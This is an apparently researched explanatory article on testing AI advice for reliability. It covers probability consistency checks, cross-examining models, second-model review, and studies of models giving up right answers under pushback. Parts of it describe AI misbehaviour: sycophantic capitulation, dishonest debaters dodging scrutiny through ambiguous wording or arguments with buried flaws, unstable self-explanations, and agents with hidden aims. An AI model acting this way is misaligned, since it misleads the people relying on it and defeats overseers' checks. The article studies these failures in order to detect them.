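The measure treats the model's probabilities as prices posted by a hypothetical market maker, who lets a trader change them. If the trader moves an event's probability from $p_0$ to $p'$, the market maker pays $\ln(p'/p_0)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\big((1-p')/(1-p_0)\big)$ if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative, in which case the trader pays. When the forecasts contradict each other, the trader can profit whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

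Suppose the model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%. The trader moves the event to $p$ and the negation to $1-p$, and earns

$$\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{p}{0.4} \;\text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \ln\frac{1-p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{1-p}{0.6} \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

The guaranteed profit is highest where the two amounts are equal, at $p \approx 0.45$. For negation, this works out to a general formula:

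$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{F(A)\,(1-F(\text{not } A))} + \sqrt{(1-F(A))\,F(\text{not } A)}\right)$$

Here that is $-2\ln(\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6}) \approx 0.01$, or about one cent. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057. Their score is worse because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of something that has only a 1% chance under the second. By this standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

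To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, the researchers used two sets of questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study, one from prediction platforms and one from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A positive number in the table means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Consistency on the conditional probability test predicted accuracy well on both sets. Consistency on the negation test predicted it moderately well on the platform questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that handled negation better were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

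One reason may be that some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks. This forecaster satisfies seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional probability rule, which requires the probability of both events happening to be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, because it would again answer 0.5.

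The correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, not far below the correlations for the combined consistency score. Because the correlations compare one forecaster with another, they could help the furniture maker choose an adviser, but not determine whether a particular answer is right.

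### What current models still get wrong

Recent models pass most of the simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested gave consistent answers about events that exclude or contain one another. The remaining failures occur on questions that depend on something the model has to work out for itself.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on whether their answers to related questions fit together. Potash gave each model a short record, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and asked in separate calls for the probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. By the expected-evidence rule, the model's direct answer for the outcome should equal the average of its answers given each cause, weighted by how probable it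 said each cause was.

Probabilities that had to add up to 100% nearly always did, but the weighted averages were less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed them by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 missed by 0.37 on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is roughly nine points for probabilities near 50%. The gaps were widest when a claim depended on several linked facts and the evidence came in words like "usually" instead of numbers, as often happens in business advice.

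Potash knew the true probability for every question, and so could test whether answers with larger gaps were less accurate. They were in all seven models, with rank correlations between gap and error of 0.40 to 0.62. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 log-odds were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. This result is more useful to someone with a single piece of advice than a ranking of forecasters. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Even the consistent answers missed by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or about five to ten percentage points near 50%.

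Some gaps are only noise. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings and compared two models with the same average gap. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps persisted across wordings and would remain if the question were repeated.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a similar betting measure to 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, and could measure the contradictions in its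 forecasts without waiting for the outcomes.

In their experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it saw all 14 related questions together. Asking them together may be a good way to get forecasts, but it ruins the test because the model can make the numbers fit as it writes them. Each question therefore needs its own session. Stray remarks in the prompt made the contradictions worse, above all a note in which the asker admitted knowing little about forecasting but mentioned a gut feeling of around 70%.

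### Repairing a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them consistent. It asks the model related questions and replaces its forecast with the trader's price, so the 50% in the worked example becomes 45%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier seen a similar trade-off when they told GPT-4 to think through the opposite question before answering. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

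*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how averaging two inconsistent forecasts can make one of them worse. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second chance can't be higher than the first. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for each. The two forecasts alone don't show whether this adjustment helps. It improves both if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

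The reasoning behind inconsistent forecasts can sometimes help correct them. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and had it forecast groups of related questions one at a time. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but typically missed by about 22 points (the root mean square). They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, together with the reasoning for each, and produce new ones. This cut the various measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score, a measure of accuracy, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model with no training for the task removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

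The furniture maker can't train a model for this, but its owners can compare the two sets of reasons. If one answer depends on a fact that the other leaves out, such as a rival's expansion plans, the owners can add that fact to both questions and ask again.

Developers can also train models directly for consistency, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several methods that have made models' probabilities more consistent with one another. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to score well without becoming more accurate. Passing a consistency test would then be weaker evidence of an adviser's accuracy than it is now.

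### Why a consistent story can be false

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. These answers are consistent with each other but useless. Consistent false answers are harder to detect when they are less absurd.

Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance that the furniture maker's customers choose kitchens mainly for their design. It gives distinctiveness an 80% chance of success if they do and 20% if they don't. The overall chance should then be $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and the adviser answers 74%. Another adviser gives only a 20% chance that customers care mainly about design but agrees with the other estimates. Its overall figure should be $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and it answers 32%. Both pass the test, although the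 first encourages the company to go ahead and the second advises against it. If customers actually buy on price, the first adviser's premise is wrong, but every further answer it derives from that premise will still fit.

People treat agreement as evidence in other settings. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) describes three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One puts John at the scene, another says he has a gun, and a third says he deposited a large sum in the bank shortly afterwards. Their statements are persuasive when taken together. But a well-composed novel is also coherent, and it usually isn't true.

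The witnesses' agreement is persuasive because they speak independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the argument to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who observed in 1946 that unreliable witnesses would be very unlikely to invent the same story separately. It also gives a proof that each witness needs some credibility. If one report alone does not change a claim's probability, adding a second independent report of the same kind will not change it either.

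One model's answers don't meet the independence condition, because they all come from the same training and perhaps the same mistaken premise. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) point out in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that when sources act in unison, the listener is no better off than with a single source. Ten answers that fit together are therefore closer to one witness's long, consistent story than to agreement among ten witnesses.

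Agreement is an imperfect guide even when the witnesses are independent. Bovens and Hartmann, who published their first version of the result in 2003, compare two sets of three reports. Let $a_i$ be the chance, before anyone speaks, that exactly $i$ of the three statements are false. Let $r$ be the witnesses' reliability, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Once the witnesses have made all three statements, the chance that every one of them is true is

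$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1(1-r) + a_2(1-r)^2 + a_3(1-r)^3}$$

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true if $r = 0.9$ | All true if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

Both sets start with a 5% chance of being entirely true. Set B is more likely to be true if the witnesses are reliable, and set A is more likely if they are less reliable. A coherence measure built only from the probabilities of the statements ranks the sets the same way however reliable the witnesses are, so it can't always put the more likely set first. Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005. Even with just two witnesses who say the same thing, no measure can both distinguish more coherent cases from less coherent ones and always favour the more likely case.

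These theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not guaranteed to be more probable, though philosophers still argue about their assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that, on almost all the established measures, a more coherent set is usually also more probable. Coherence is therefore still a rule of thumb, but the exceptions depend on how reliable the source is, which is what the furniture maker was trying to find out.

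A partial remedy is to include some related questions whose answers the company can look up. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took facts that a model had stated correctly in all 30 attempts, then gave it misleading context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In further tests, answers held up better when the model also knew related facts. When other AI agents pushed a wrong answer, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16.0 points on the facts best supported by its related knowledge and by 25.7 points on the worst supported. Every answer in these tests was right to begin with, so they don't show that well-supported answers are more likely to be true. Still, if the owners look up what local retailers charge for kitchens and the adviser is wrong, they have found a false premise that comparing its answers with each other would not have revealed.

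### Writing the questions for one decision

The owners first need a claim that will turn out plainly true or false, such as "Profit in 2029 will be higher than in 2026." "Distinctiveness is the better strategy" is unsuitable because no probability rule applies to it. Every question must begin with the same assumption, that the company switches to distinctive designs in January 2027. The owners then choose something outside their control that affects the result, such as the arrival of a low-cost rival. Suppose they put each question to the model in five fresh sessions and take the middle answer.

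| Question, assuming the company makes the switch | Answer | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Will profit in 2029 be higher than in 2026? | 70% | |
| Will it be the same or lower? | 32% | 30% |
| Will it be at least a fifth higher? | 45% | 70% or less |
| Will a low-cost rival open nearby before 2029? | 70% | |
| If one opens, will profit be higher? | 35% | |
| If none opens, will profit be higher? | 85% | |
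| Will a rival open and profit still be higher? | 25% | $0.70 \times 0.35 = 24.5\%$ |

The first two answers add up to 102%, which gives an arbitrage score of about 0.0005, far below the threshold for a failure. But under the expected-evidence rule, the answers about the rival imply that the chance of higher profit is $0.70 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.85 = 0.50$, whereas the model's direct answer was 70%. That gap is about 0.85 log-odds, well above the level that was associated with large errors in Potash's tests. If the owners would make the switch at 70% but not at 50%, the contradiction affects their decision.

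The owners shouldn't assume that the more detailed calculation is better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers conflicted in Potash's tests, the calculation from the parts was usually closer to the truth, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The owners should check whether the reasons given for the 70% mention a rival.

The questions need careful wording, because a sloppy one can make consistent answers look contradictory. The probabilities for "Will profit rise?" and "Will profit fall?" needn't add up to 100%, since profit might stay the same. Dates and definitions have to match as well. A language model can draft the questions if something screens them afterwards. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write theirs, and a model acting as judge rejected about 9% of the groups in which exactly one outcome was supposed to happen. The researchers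 then read 150 approved groups of all kinds and found no mistakes. The questions should also be ones somebody might really ask. Paleka and colleagues screened out odd combinations, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

The opening assumption should describe a choice this company makes. Asking how many of the companies that switched did better is a different question, because those companies may already have been stronger. Fluri and colleagues say their framework, as it stands, doesn't work for predictions that influence their own outcome. Without the assumption, a pessimistic forecast could lead the owners to drop the plan, and the model's answer might reflect that.

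Some checks need no probabilities. In separate sessions, the owners can ask the model to choose between distinctive design and low prices, between low prices and faster delivery, and between faster delivery and distinctive design. If it picks the first option each time, its choices form a circle and can't all be right. As in the bail test, the owners can also make the facts steadily worse for the strategy, for example by raising the share of customers who buy mainly on price from 30% to 60% while keeping everything else the same. If the model becomes more confident in distinctive design as that share rises, at least one of its answers is wrong.

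## Cross-examining the adviser

The furniture maker's owners wrote their seven questions about the switch before they had seen any answers. The answers about a low-cost rival then contradicted the direct forecast of higher profit, so the natural next question is how many customers the rival would take, and how quickly. The owners could have included that question in the original list only by guessing where the contradiction would appear. Cross-examination lets them ask it as soon as they see the contradiction.

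*Who Wrote This?* (2026), which is about telling AI-written text from human writing, explains why this flexibility can only help an ideal examiner. Suppose the examiner reads a transcript and has to decide whether a sound or an unsound adviser produced it, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two advisers' transcripts differ, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (no overlap). An examiner who is free to adapt could still ignore the answers and read from a fixed list, so the best adaptive questioning separates the advisers at least as well as the best fixed list.

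Choosing each question based on the previous answer can also save many questions. Suppose an adviser might give any of three reasons for its recommendation, each reason might rest on any of three grounds, and each ground might rest on any of three facts. An examiner who follows the answers reaches the fact in three questions, while a list prepared in advance to cover every possibility needs 1 + 3 + 9 = 13.

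The other benefit is that the model commits to an answer before the owners say why they need it. If they ask how long a competitor would need to copy a kitchen design, and only later mention that the whole plan depends on the figure, the model can't have chosen it to suit the plan. As in a consistency check, the questions have to go to fresh sessions, which are in effect new copies of the model.

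### How to question a model

1. **Fix the claim.** The owners write it as a sentence that could turn out false, such as "Switching to distinctive designs in January 2027 will make profit higher in 2029 than in 2026."
2. **Ask for premises and implications.** In one session, they ask what has to be true for the claim to hold, and what they should expect to see within a year if it does.
3. **Question fresh copies.** They turn each premise into a neutral question and put it to several new sessions, which get the facts about the company but not the recommendation or one another's answers.
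4. **Compare.** They set the answers beside the premises.
5. **Press the weakest premise.** They ask what it depends on, again in fresh sessions, until they reach something they can look up or something that wouldn't affect the decision.

Suppose the model lists three premises: customers care more about design than price, rivals will need two years to copy the designs, and the workshop needs no new machinery. Five fresh copies of the model all estimate that copying a kitchen design takes six to twelve months. The owners now know to question the second premise, and can ask what would happen to the profit margin if a rival had similar kitchens on sale within a year.

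Step 2 asks the model for an argument rather than an explanation of why it gave its advice, because such explanations may be unreliable. *BELLS-O* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one of its decisions in seven separate follow-ups, some of which accepted the decision while others contested it. The explanations changed with the framing of the question, though they should have been similar if the model had been reporting a stable cause. The test was small and used a single model, but it is a good reason to treat the argument's premises as claims to test, whether or not they influenced the model's recommendation.

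*Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), which tries to uncover the hidden aims of AI agents on social networks, borrows three techniques from interview psychology: an unexpected question about how the agent works, a request for checkable specifics, and a statement about the agent's objective for it to confirm or correct. The interrogator picks one of four questions at random for each technique, so the agent can't know which to prepare for. For the furniture maker, the request for specifics is probably the most useful. If the model cites similar companies that switched successfully, the owners can ask for their names and when they switched.

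### One model examining another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated the process. An examiner model receives a claim and writes questions for the examinee, the model that made the claim. The examiner reads the answers, asks follow-up questions for up to five rounds, and then judges the claim correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim. The same model can be both examiner and examinee, with different instructions for each role.

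They tested claims by ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B, all now very old, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. The table shows the results when ChatGPT cross-examined its own claims, with a majority vote over three examinations. The last two columns give likelihood ratios estimated from the published scores, first for a claim that passes cross-examination and then for a claim that the model confirms when asked "Are you sure?"

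| Question set | Claims that were right | Rejected claims that were false | False claims rejected | Ratio: survives questioning | Ratio: "Are you sure?" "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 5.3 | 1.4 |

A user who is 70% confident in an answer would become about 90% confident if it passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 4, and about 75% confident if the ratio were 1.3. On these questions, cross-examination was therefore a far better test than asking the model whether it was sure.

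It is less clear that the follow-up questions caused the improvement. When GPT-3 examined itself, removing them lowered the F1 score, which combines the two middle columns, from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA. But the higher scores come from the version that used three examinations and a vote. A single examination with follow-ups beat the version without them by only 0.2 to 3.9 points across the four sets. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, as seems likely, most of the apparent gain came from voting.

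The method also missed some false claims. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that, in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one supporting question wrongly. They suspect that the model had learned a consistent set of false facts. Their design may have made this worse, because both models had access to the earlier rounds, which allowed the examinee to match its answers to its claim. Deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch. When the researchers told ChatGPT to make up a wrong answer, the examiner rejected between 87% and 98% of the results, probably because ChatGPT could produce the right answer and had no instruction to keep defending the wrong one.

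These ratios may not carry over to current models. Stronger examiners should ask better questions, but cross-examination is most likely to miss self-consistent errors, and Tan and colleagues found that these were no rarer in larger models.

Later work has developed parts of the method. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) writes follow-up questions from a model's explanation and checks the answers against that explanation. In its best version, 45% of the questions got top marks from at least two human evaluators, but 30% were failures, so owners who let a model draft their questions should read them before using them. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) concludes that breaking a question into parts doesn't supply knowledge a model lacks, but does help it say "I don't know". Such an admission about a key premise would be useful to the furniture maker.

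*Did you lie?* (2026) asked models whether they had lied in their last message, and trained a classifier to detect lies from the models' internal activity as they answered yes or no, rather than from the answers themselves. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. The owners can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they have no access to its internal activity.

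### Vague answers and buried flaws

An adviser can also get through questioning by never saying anything definite. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano saw this at OpenAI when they tested debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two models argue for different answers and a person judges. People stood in for the models and argued about tricky physics problems. The dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or used ambiguous words.

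In a simple case, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10". Each statement is defensible if "between" includes 5, but adding them counts 5 twice. Whichever statement the opponent attacks, the debater defends it by choosing the meaning of "between" that makes it true.

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues added a cross-examination rule to stop this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made the statement and show the judge the copy's answers. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second statement is false. If it answers that both ranges include 5, the two statements count 5 twice and no longer add up to five primes.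 If different copies give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

The furniture maker can do much the same with any chatbot that lets users go back to an earlier message and continue from there. Suppose the chatbot's advice is that distinctive kitchens will appeal to customers and cost little to develop. Before challenging either claim, the owners return to the original recommendation and ask what "distinctive" means. The answer sets one meaning for both claims. Without it, the word could refer to hand-carved doors in the claim about appeal and to a new range of colours in the claim about cost.

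The rule did not help against long arguments with a flaw that neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a very large number that a fast test shows isn't prime, but whose factors nobody knows a fast way to find. A dishonest debater can argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater answers every question clearly and consistently. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found that people could build arguments like this for every physics problem they were studying.

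Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and an examiner has time to check 20 at random. The flawed argument passes 98% of the time and a sound one always passes, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is only 1.02. A pass is therefore very weak evidence that the argument is sound, but it may decide a debate. In the cross-examination protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies, the examiner can accept or object to each step, and the side making the claim wins if the examiner never objects.

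Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid the problem by having the opponent give a probability for each part of the argument, so that it no longer has to name the flawed part. This works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is safer for the furniture maker to insist on short arguments. The owners can test every premise in an argument that has three, but a forecast built from 200 estimates might pass every question they have time to ask and still be wrong.

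### Whether consistency gives liars away

Lawyers and police officers have long treated inconsistency as a sign of lying, but the evidence for this is thin. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table shows how much less consistent liars were than truth-tellers, in standard deviations. The last column converts this into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, assuming both groups' scores follow a bell curve.

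| What the researchers compared | Nearest check on a model | Gap | Liar less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | Contradictions within one reply | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's separate statements | Repeated questions in one chat | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | Answers from fresh copies | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | Facts the owners can look up | 1.38 | 84% |

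*Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a plausible explanation for the near-zero result for separate statements. Liars prepare a story and repeat it, while honest people reconstruct what happened each time, and their accounts change because memory is unreliable. *Verbal Lie Detection* adds that liars keep their stories simple, partly because they may expect more interviews.

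Masip and colleagues designed an interview that makes repeating a story harder. Some participants committed a mock crime and others did innocent tasks, but all had to convince an interviewer that they had done the innocent tasks. The interviewer asked about small details, such as the colour of an office door, and wanted quick replies. A week later, without warning, the participants had to answer the same questions again. The liars were less consistent than the truth-tellers, and judging people by consistency alone classified about 70% of them correctly. Judging them by how evasive their answers were was right for around 85%, and checking the answers against the facts was right for over 90%. The interviewers' own judgements were right for only 54%.

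A fresh copy of a model has no access to the first session, so it can't repeat the answers given there. But if the model learned something false in training, the fresh copy will repeat that too.

The gap in the bottom row was largest when interviewers revealed their evidence late or gradually. The owners should therefore look up local rivals' prices before the session, ask the model for its estimate, and only then mention the real prices.

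Bad advice is often an honest mistake, so research on honest memory may be a better guide than research on lying. *That’s not what you said the first time* describes experiments in which people repeatedly recalled the same list of items. Items they reported inconsistently were less accurate, and people with many inconsistencies were also less accurate about the items they recalled every time. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which contradictory details were only 49% accurate, while details that appeared only in the first account were 93% accurate and those that appeared only in the second were 87% accurate, compared with 95% for consistent details. If models behave similarly, the owners should worry when two sessions give opposite answers, but not much when one session gives a reason that another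 leaves out.

### Giving up right answers under pressure

Hostile questioning can also make a true account less accurate. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), witnesses watched a video of a crime, and about four weeks later a trainee barrister questioned them and tried to change their minds on four points. 73% of the witnesses changed their answer on at least one point. They changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by 26%.

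In a later experiment, 151 people answered questions about a mock theft and then had a second round in the style of a cross-examination, full of leading questions and double negatives. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. Because they had started with far more right answers, they changed 724 right answers and only 369 wrong ones. An answer they kept was somewhat more likely to be right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

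Small language models do worse. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions, using four kinds of pushback, including simple doubt and emotional appeals. The models replaced 42% and 43% of their right answers with wrong ones, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model that is right 70% of the time would be right only about 45% of the time after a challenge. Pushing back would raise accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about a quarter of the time.

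Larger models give in less often when challenged, but still too often for a changed answer to be informative by itself. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and that a false assertion by the user changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false assertions in 18% of trials. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) covers sixty models and many kinds of pressure, not only disputes about facts. More capable models gave in less often, and results differed greatly between developers.

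Repeating the challenge makes accuracy worse. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) followed each question with nine identical prompts. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6% to a low of 26.8% when the prompt was "Are you sure?" and from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% when it was "You are wrong".

*Certainty robustness* (2026) points out that a model that never changes its answer is no better, because it also stands by its mistakes. The owners want a question that gives the model a reason to reconsider without hinting at what they would like to hear. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two parts of a typical challenge, the disagreement and the alternative answer. For short factual answers, the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect, which is another reason for the owners to keep their own opinion out of the question. Challenges without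 an alternative still turned some right answers into wrong ones, and they did not correct wrong answers.

Users should also let the model finish its reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of its reply. When the limit cut the reply short, the model gave up 38.7% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% when it had room to finish. Harder questions probably led to longer replies, which may explain part of the difference, but demanding a one-word answer still seems unwise.

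These are reasons to ask about premises rather than challenge the conclusion. "Are you sure our customers care about design?" encourages the model to back down. "What share of the kitchens sold in this area last year cost more than ours?" doesn't show which answer the owners want, and a local trade association may be able to check the figure.

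## Choosing and consulting a second model

Fresh copies of a model repeat the errors it learned in training, so the furniture maker's owners are more likely to catch those errors if they consult a second model from another company.

They can ask the second model for a blind answer or a review. For a blind answer, they send it the original question and the facts about the company, but not the first model's recommendation. For a review, they also include the recommendation and ask what is wrong with it.

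### Blind answers and reviews

A blind answer tests the conclusion. If the second model recommends low prices, or an option the first never mentioned, the owners know that the choice is less clear than it looked. They need a review to find out whether the first model left out a cost or added up a column wrongly, because only a reviewer works through the first model's text.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In one comparison, a new session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Only 35 errors appeared in both lists, so together the two reviews found 85 and missed 65. Two reviews by Claude found 64 between them. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be chance, so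 the mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. The study is small, and a program decided which findings matched a planted error, so the counts are approximate.

Review is weak mainly because the reviewer reads another model's answer before working out its own. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B counts the whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the 11 primes up to 31, so the correct answer is 11. Llama stops its list of primes at 29 and answers 10. Qwen3-8B gets 11 when it answers alone. When it reviews Llama's solution, it works out the correct limit but copies the list that stops at 29, and also answers 10.

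Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of models on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning, and had each model in a pair review the other. The most revealing questions are those that the first model gets wrong and the reviewer gets right when it answers alone. The table shows roughly what happens to 100 such questions.

| Result of the review | Stronger model reviews weaker | Weaker model reviews stronger |
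|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 40 | 17 |
| Keeps the first model's wrong answer | 32 | 54 |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 28 | 29 |

Without seeing the first model's answers, the second model would have contradicted it on all 100 questions. When reviewing those answers, the stronger model approved the wrong answer on about a third of the questions, and the weaker model did so on more than half. Reviewers shown their own right answers instead kept over 90% of them, so reading a second time was not the problem.

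Reviews raise fewer false alarms than blind answers. On questions that only the first model could answer correctly, the final answer stayed right 76% of the time with a stronger reviewer and 85% with a weaker one. A blind answer would have contradicted the first model every time. A blind answer is the more sensitive test, but its disagreement with the first model is weaker evidence of an error than a reviewer's objection.

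Reviews can also look more useful than they are. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 percentage points over Llama alone, but Qwen would have scored another 6.4 points higher answering the questions on its own. Reviewed answers were clearly more accurate than the stronger model alone in only nine of the 96 combinations of model and reviewer. Owners who think the second model is better than the first should ask it the question directly.

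These were mostly small models, with at most 72 billion parameters, answering questions that a program could mark. The largest commercial models may be better at resisting a wrong draft. However, Zhang and Shrestha let Qwen3-8B reason at length before replying in two of the mathematics tests, and its reviews still scored about three points below its own answers.

Asking the reviewer to commit to its own answer before judging the draft didn't help either. Reviewers kept 55% of their right answers with this instruction and 61% without it. The draft was already in the prompt when they answered. Even a number can influence a reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models changed their marks when the prompt included a made-up score from an earlier evaluation. The owners should therefore get the blind answer in a new chat, before showing the second model the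 first model's recommendation or confidence. They can ask for a review afterwards.

If the two answers conflict, the owners should compare the reasons and look for the fact on which the answers differ. If one model assumes that customers replace a kitchen every ten years and the other assumes twenty, the owners can look that up. They shouldn't simply take the more confident answer. Zhang and Shrestha tried that rule, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models gave their own words, and it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. Their small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, scored 1.2 points above the stronger model, but the owners have no such questions to train one on.

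### Microsoft's Critique and Model Council

Microsoft sells both procedures as part of Researcher, the tool in its Copilot assistant that writes long reports using the web and a company's own files. It introduced them in March 2026, first to customers in an early-access programme.

In Critique, according to Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it, improving its structure, filling gaps and checking that key statements have clear citations. The user receives the revised report. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as the automatic choice wherever a company has enabled Anthropic's models, so an employee may receive a reviewed report without having asked for one.

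Microsoft's Model Council is closer to asking two models the same question without showing either one the other's answer. GPT and Claude each write a full report, and Microsoft keeps both and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them mentions.

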